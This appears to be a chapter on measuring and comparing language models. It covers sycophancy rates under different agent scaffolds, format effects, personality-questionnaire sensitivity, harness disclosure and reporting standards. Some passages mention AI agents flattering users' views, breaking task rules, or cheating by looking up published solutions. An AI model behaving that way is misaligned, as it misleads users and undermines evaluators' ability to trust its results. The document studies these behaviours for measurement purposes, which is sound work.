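In the sycophancy benchmark, users describe themselves and their views before asking for an opinion. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's view.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
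| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Map-reduce hardly changed the average, but Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama gained 18.8. A ceiling effect can't explain the opposite signs, because they remain in log-odds (−0.70 and +1.23). Opus also fell from first place to third. Its overall rate would be 47% if a tenth of its use went through map-reduce and the rest were direct calls, and 41% if half went through map-reduce.

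In map-reduce, each model writes its own sub-questions, which may explain the difference. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50% of the items, and Llama for 26%. When Opus did so, it resisted the user's view 19% of the time, compared with 46% otherwise. This analysis wasn't planned in advance, and the user's views may have been harder to resist on the items where Opus mentioned them.

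### How much of the effect comes from the answer format?

The sub-questions in map-reduce almost never included the multiple-choice options, which reappeared only in the final step. To test the effect of this, *Safety Under Scaffolding* added the options to every sub-question for 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. Across five models, ordinary map-reduce had reduced the number of correct answers by 173 out of 1,000, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share recovered was 91% for Opus, 40% to 66% for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and zero for Llama. The new version also told the model to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery. Nobody ran this check on sycophancy, where the scaffold's effects differed most between models.

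An earlier post about the same study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The revised paper instead says that its data can't separate the effects of format from those of reasoning.

A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended formats using 220 matched items and five models. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

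| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change (points) | Change (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | +0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | +0.39 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | +2.0 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | −0.06 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −0.60 |

The post had reported a 16.2-point gap for BBQ because it put the multiple-choice score at 83.0%. Even the revised change in logits is imprecise, since it is based on a comparison of 34 wrong answers with 5.

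Switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers affected models far more unevenly on sycophancy than on MMLU. Every model lost 7 to 11 points on MMLU. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 3 points and Opus gained 33, so GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice but Opus led in open-ended answers. Some of the gains may come from scoring, because models can hedge in open-ended answers and a judge may count hedging as resistance.

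### Personality questionnaires

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much a model's questionnaire answers depend on the wording of the prompt. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two personality questionnaires. Each model answered as one of five invented personas. For each persona, they combined five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the instructions, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options (such as 1–5 or A–E), which made 625 prompts per persona and item that should all get the same answer.

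On the Big Five questionnaire, the answer probabilities from two equivalent prompts differed by 0.5 to 1.05 steps on average, depending on the model. This distance is the average number of steps that probability must move along the five-point scale to turn one set of answer probabilities into the other. In most models, changing the instructions or option symbols shifted the probabilities more than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

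Schwager and colleagues then calculated what share of the explained variation came from wording and symbols rather than the persona. That share exceeded 50% for most items in most models. The largest models did better, but even they had items above 50%.

This threshold is less damning than it sounds, because it compares the combined effect of four sources of variation with the effect of one. If each of the four explained 10% of the variation and the persona explained 30%, their share would be 40/70, or 57%, even though the persona mattered three times as much as any one of them. The share also depends on how different the five personas are, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs may provide little information about the traits in question. They also read answers from option probabilities, which Hua and colleagues found can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. The results are a good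 reason to distrust personality scores from small models, but they don't show that larger models are equally sensitive.

Two types of question about the same trait can give unrelated rankings of models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items for 12 tendencies of language models, such as verbosity and readiness to refuse. In 240 direct items, models rated how well a statement described them. In 60 scenario items, they chose which of four replies they would give. Every model answered each item 30 times. Across models, the correlation between direct and scenario scores for the same tendency averaged −0.07.

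With only five scenarios per tendency, the scenario scores are probably imprecise, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would still produce an observed correlation of about 0.34. The direct items were consistent with one another, so a researcher who used only those would have seen no sign of a problem.

The direct items were also poor predictors of the models' behaviour. Contreras had 151 people rate a sample of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and the ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded. Describing one's behaviour, choosing among replies and writing a reply seem to be three different tasks for these models, so switching between them is a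 bigger change than using a new prompt template on an ability benchmark.

### Moral judgements with reasoning on and off

Other tests of behaviour are much more stable. Madur asked five frontier models whether the action in each of 100 moral scenarios was acceptable, with light reasoning on and off. Agreement between the models was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

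Reasoning reversed only 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts, although agreement could have stayed the same even if every model's verdicts had changed. Some of these reversals are probably noise, because verdicts also varied between repeated runs of the same setting on up to 7% of the scenarios. Each model also gave the same verdict on both versions of a paraphrased scenario in at least nine of ten pairs.

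On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 (95% interval for the change, −0.05 to 0.36). Some increase was likely anyway, because Madur chose these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, and chance disagreements tend to disappear in a second test. Similarly, agreement on the other 79 scenarios started at 1.00, so it could not rise, and it fell to 0.95.

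### Is there a general difference?

These studies don't show that tests of behaviour generally depend more on conditions than tests of ability. Reasoning changed few moral verdicts, but in Kojima and colleagues' experiments it raised accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from 18% to 79%. In the format experiment, the change in log-odds was larger on MMLU than on TruthfulQA. Conditions can also have opposite effects on different models in tests of ability. In Starace's experiment on GAIA, Haiku did much better with one scaffold that had a planner and Gemini did better with the other.

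Comparisons between studies are also unreliable because the scoring differs. Tests of behaviour need a judge more often than tests of ability do, and the choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the measured change in one of DeepSeek's scores was a fall of 14.2 points when a program detected refusals by keywords, but a rise of 3.6 points when a language model was the judge. The questionnaire results from small models may be due as much to those models as to personality tests.

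The fairest comparison would give the same models tests of both kinds in the same conditions, with a fixed answer key for each. *Safety Under Scaffolding* comes close by including 500 two-option factual questions about AI as a control in all four configurations. Scores on these questions were more stable than those on BBQ or TruthfulQA, and the only significant change was a gain of 10.8 points for Opus with map-reduce. But map-reduce switched 31% of the answers between right and wrong, more than on any of the safety benchmarks. Guessing probably accounts for many of these switches, since Opus scored only 49% when asked directly. Without repeated runs in each configuration, the stable average doesn't show that the factual test measured the same thing throughout.

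## How should scores be collected and reported so that they can be compared?

Evaluators can still compare models when invariance fails, but they have to decide which conditions the comparison covers, and that choice can change which model wins. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* tested three models in three versions of a harness on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal version keeps the whole history in context and never retries a failed tool call. The improved version compresses the history, retries failed calls and offers fewer tools. The full version also checks the model's work at each step and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the average of two runs.

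| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |

Each model leads in one harness. The margins are too small to tell which model is better, but the split shows how the result can depend on the evaluator's policy. There are four main policies, each suited to a different use.

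| Policy | Main use | What the comparison assumes | Leader here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference condition for all | Research comparisons | Models gain about equally from other conditions, if the ranking is to hold there | Depends on the harness |
| Best elicitation for each model | Capability ceilings | Each model gets similar effort, and no scaffold supplies the tested skill | GLM-5.1 |
| Average over sampled conditions | General rankings | The sample represents the intended range of conditions | GPT-5.4 |
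| Model and scaffold as one examinee | Purchasing | The buyer will use the same system on similar tasks | GLM-5.1 in the full harness |

### The argument for disclosing the harness

An agent's score reflects its harness as well as its model, and *Stop Comparing* argues that among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more. On SWE-bench Pro, the scores of six leading models differed by at most 4.9 points in the SEAL scaffold, about half of what Claude Opus 4.5 gained when it was run in Claude Code instead. The paper concludes that a comparison of models is valid only if evaluators disclose the harness and either hold it fixed or vary it deliberately and report its effect separately.

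In the experiment above, the variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. The ratio was this high in large part because the researchers chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

Most of the harness variance does not affect how models rank within one harness. Harness effects shared by all three models account for 87.5% of the total variance in the nine scores, the interaction between model and harness for 9.5%, and differences between the models' averages for 3%. The interaction can reorder the models and is about three times as large as the variance between their averages, though it includes some noise.

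The paper also reports that, when each pair of models was compared across each pair of harnesses, their order reversed in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three harnesses, but it would occur 47% of the time even if the order in each harness were random. The reversals therefore mainly confirm that the three models were close.

Evaluators should disclose the scaffold even if it affects scores less than the model does. Liu and Han found that three mature coding scaffolds usually gave similar scores, but one model scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode. Readers can't tell whether a score might be affected in this way unless they know which scaffold the evaluator used.

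### One reference condition for every model

There is a good statistical argument for running every model in the same fixed scaffold: any effect that the models all share cancels out of the ranking, including the 87.5% in the experiment above. Adding a new model also takes only one set of runs, others can repeat the test, and a developer can't raise a model's rank by building a better scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends a standardised scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

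Any scaffold suits some models better than others. A ranking from mini-SWE-agent is valid for that scaffold, but extending it to others assumes that these differences in fit are small compared with the gaps between models. Evaluators can test this assumption by running a few closely ranked models in a second, very different scaffold. If the order changes, they should report those models as tied.

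Reference conditions also go out of date. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If one model scored 60% before the upgrade and another scored 65% after it, the two scores are not directly comparable. The simplest remedy is to rerun the first model on the new scaffold, if its developer still offers it.

### The best elicitation for each model

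The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but that how much they should standardise the way models produce answers depends on the goal. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous learns little from testing it under conditions that handicap it, such as a prompt that works badly for it, because the model might do better under other conditions. For the same reason, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess frontier capabilities.

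Reporting the highest score from many settings would inflate the result, because some settings score well by chance. The Network therefore advises evaluators to split the items into three sets: two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the only results they report. Scoring on fewer items makes the final score less precise. With a 500-item benchmark, a model that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points on the final set, compared with 2.2 on the whole benchmark. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

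Comparing two models' best scores also requires similar tuning effort on each. If a developer tries 50 configurations for its own model and two for a competitor's, part of the gap comes from the extra tuning. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each model the same number of configurations or the same tuning budget, and by publishing the configurations they rejected. Even then, the best score found is a lower limit on what the model can do, since a better configuration may exist.

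### An average over sampled conditions

A general claim such as "model A is a better agent than model B" calls for results from several scaffolds. With a limited number of runs, this means testing fewer tasks in each. The reliability formula from Hardy and colleagues shows whether the exchange is worthwhile. With the same variances as in the earlier example (1 for models, 1 for model-task, 0.5 for model-scaffold and 3.29 for the rest), 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds give a reliability of

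1 / (1 + 1/25 + 0.5/4 + 3.29/100) = 0.83.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.77 |
| 25 tasks, 4 scaffolds | 100 | 0.83 |
| 14 tasks, 7 scaffolds | 98 | 0.85 |
| 5 tasks, 20 scaffolds | 100 | 0.79 |

Using four scaffolds gives most of the possible gain. With more than about seven, the ranking depends too much on which few tasks the evaluator picked. Each extra scaffold also takes engineering work that isn't counted in the number of runs, so two to four may be the practical range.

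The evaluator could instead give each of the four scaffolds a different set of 25 tasks and run every model on the same task-scaffold pairings. This would average the model-task interaction over 100 tasks and raise the reliability to 0.86. But no task would run in two scaffolds, so the evaluator could not use the results to test for DIF.

If the models varied as much as in Bulut's crossed SWE-bench runs, 100 tasks in one scaffold would already give a reliability of 0.90. An evaluator can estimate the variances in a small pilot before deciding. The average also depends on which scaffolds the sample includes. Four near-copies of the same coding agent would give much less information about other scaffolds than the formula implies.

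A ranking meant to cover agent tasks of all kinds also needs several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise its reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

They also estimated each model's general ability from the nine benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

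### The model and scaffold as one examinee

Someone buying a coding agent doesn't need to know how much of its success comes from the model. The *Data* chapter treats each model-scaffold combination as a separate examinee, with its own row in the results table. This policy requires no invariance between scaffolds, because it doesn't attribute the score to the model alone. It does assume the buyer will use the same version, with similar limits, on similar tasks.

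Cost matters more here than in the other comparisons. In the experiment above, GLM-5.1 solved 16% more tasks in the full harness than in the improved one, but its runs cost 54% more. Buyers need both figures because whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on the value of a solved task. They also need separate results for the kinds of task they care about, since two systems with equal averages may solve different tasks.

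### Linking scores when only some items are stable

Sometimes an evaluator has to compare scores from two conditions because the older model is no longer available. This requires linking, which puts abilities estimated in separate conditions on one scale. It can work even if many items have shifted, provided that some anchor items have kept their difficulty:

1. Run a group of available models in both conditions.
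2. Choose anchors for which there is an independent reason to expect stability, and check them on models not used to choose them.
3. Give each anchor the same difficulty and discrimination in both conditions, but let the other items differ.
4. Repeat the analysis with other defensible sets of anchors.

Psychometricians call this partial invariance. The items that shifted still help rank models within each condition, but they don't affect the link between the scales.

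Suppose an old model has ability 1.0 on the old scale, and a new model has ability 0.6 on the new one. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.1 on the new one, so the analyst adds 0.3 to the new model's ability. This puts it at 0.9, slightly below the old model. If another reasonable set of anchors has averages of 0.2 and −0.6, the analyst adds 0.8, and the new model is ahead at 1.4. The analyst then can't tell from these data which model is better.

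More runs won't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of anchors, the shared tasks used to link scores across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' results imply that a task's relative difficulty shifts between scaffolds with a standard deviation of about 1.46 logits. With 25 anchors chosen at random, the link would have a standard error of about 1.46/√25, or 0.29 logits, however precisely the evaluator measured each task. Well-chosen anchors should reduce this error, but the evaluator has to show that their relative difficulty is stable across scaffolds.

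The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, faced this problem in 2015, when 57 of the 72 participating countries and economies took the test on computers instead of paper. The OECD, which runs PISA, wanted to keep the new scores comparable with those from earlier years.

In a field trial the year before, the organisers randomly assigned students to paper or computer versions of the same questions. Random assignment made the two groups equally able on average, so a question that was harder for the computer group was probably harder because of the computer. The organisers used the questions that worked the same way in both versions as the link to the old scale. For many of the others, they kept the same discrimination but set a separate difficulty for the computer version.

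In a 2018 analysis of field-trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden, John Jerrim and colleagues found that students did worse on computer than on paper, and that the OECD's adjustment reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. The OECD had estimated the questions' shifts from many countries together, which can't correct for a disadvantage specific to one country. Similarly, when linking AI scores, correcting each item by the same amount for every model removes the shifts that all models share, but not the extra benefit that a scaffold gives to one model.

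### What to publish

Other researchers can check a comparison, or link it to later results, only if the evaluator publishes enough detail.

| What to publish | Details |
|---|---|
| Item-level results | The outcome of every attempt at every item, with a fixed identifier for each item |
| Model | Exact version, provider and date of the run |
| Prompt | The full text, including system instructions and worked examples |
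| Reasoning | The reasoning setting and the sampling settings |
| Scaffold | Code version, tools, rules for trimming context and retrying, and software environment |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and the amounts used |
| Attempts | Their number, any feedback between them, and how they combine into a score |
| Scoring | Code version and, if a model is the judge, its version and prompt |

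Item-level results are the most useful addition, because every DIF test needs them. Jiang and colleagues compare publishing only a benchmark average to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to judge the questions. They have started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level data. An evaluator who wants to keep questions secret so that developers can't train on them can still publish results with anonymous item numbers. Those results are enough for a DIF test, but finding out why an item shifted requires access to its text.

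Item-level results also help to expose faulty questions. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman et al., 2026) describes a revision of GSM8K that removed about 8.8% of its items as flawed. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, and its rank among eleven models rose from ninth to second. Removing items can't explain all of the increase in score, because even if the model had failed every removed item, its score would have risen only to 88.7%. The rest may come from regrading answers such as "$7.00", which the original scorer had rejected for not matching "$7". Readers could find the cause if they had the item-level results and both versions of the scoring code.

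A benchmark's name doesn't identify the prompt or settings used. Epoch AI found that four software packages for running GPQA Diamond used different prompts, and that their default temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's answers, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences between these scores weren't statistically significant.

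The provider that runs a model can also affect its score. In one of Epoch AI's tests, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the provider, so OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three supposed reasoning levels. To someone who saw only that provider's results, reasoning effort would have seemed to make no difference.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) says that evaluators can claim that budgets are exactly equal only if they set a common limit in advance, with rules for how each system may divide it. Without those rules, one system could use its tokens on a single long run and another on ten short ones. NIST, the US standards agency, advises benchmark designers to standardise what agents are allowed to do, partly so that evaluators can recognise cheating. If one evaluator lets agents search the web for a published solution and another doesn't, their scores aren't comparable.

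*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that reports separate tasks that an agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. An agent might fix the bug in 60 of 100 tasks but break a rule in 10 of those 60. One evaluator could then report 60% and another 50% for the same system and the same results.

### What evaluators disclosed in 2026

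Public reports in 2026 usually fell far short of this list. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the results on agent benchmarks recorded the evaluation plan or its limits.

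For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both developers and outside evaluators, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% suggest that some details may have been lost when software converted the original reports into a common format. The study is therefore better evidence of what readers can find in public databases than of what each developer originally reported.

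Differences between reported scores are hard to explain when the evaluation settings are missing. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The cause could have been the prompt, the scaffold, the budget or an error, and the available records were often not enough to tell which.

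In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored the papers that introduced well-known benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. None fully identified the software environment either, which requires a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents because those contents can change while the name stays the same. A single auditor did the scoring, and the original papers may disclose less than later leaderboards for the same benchmarks.

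Some evaluators disclose important details. Epoch AI, for example, announced its scaffold upgrade and says that it uses 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Readers therefore know not to compare its current scores directly with results on all 500 tasks or with its own scores from before the upgrade.

From January to March 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft of voluntary practices, including comments from people who buy AI systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a reporting template for dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed the template with experts from government, civil society and AI companies.

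Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and think automatic recording would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote an addition of about 30 lines for each of two open-source agent tools. These additions save the settings to a file at the end of every run. A leaderboard could require such a file with each submission and display any missing fields beside the score.
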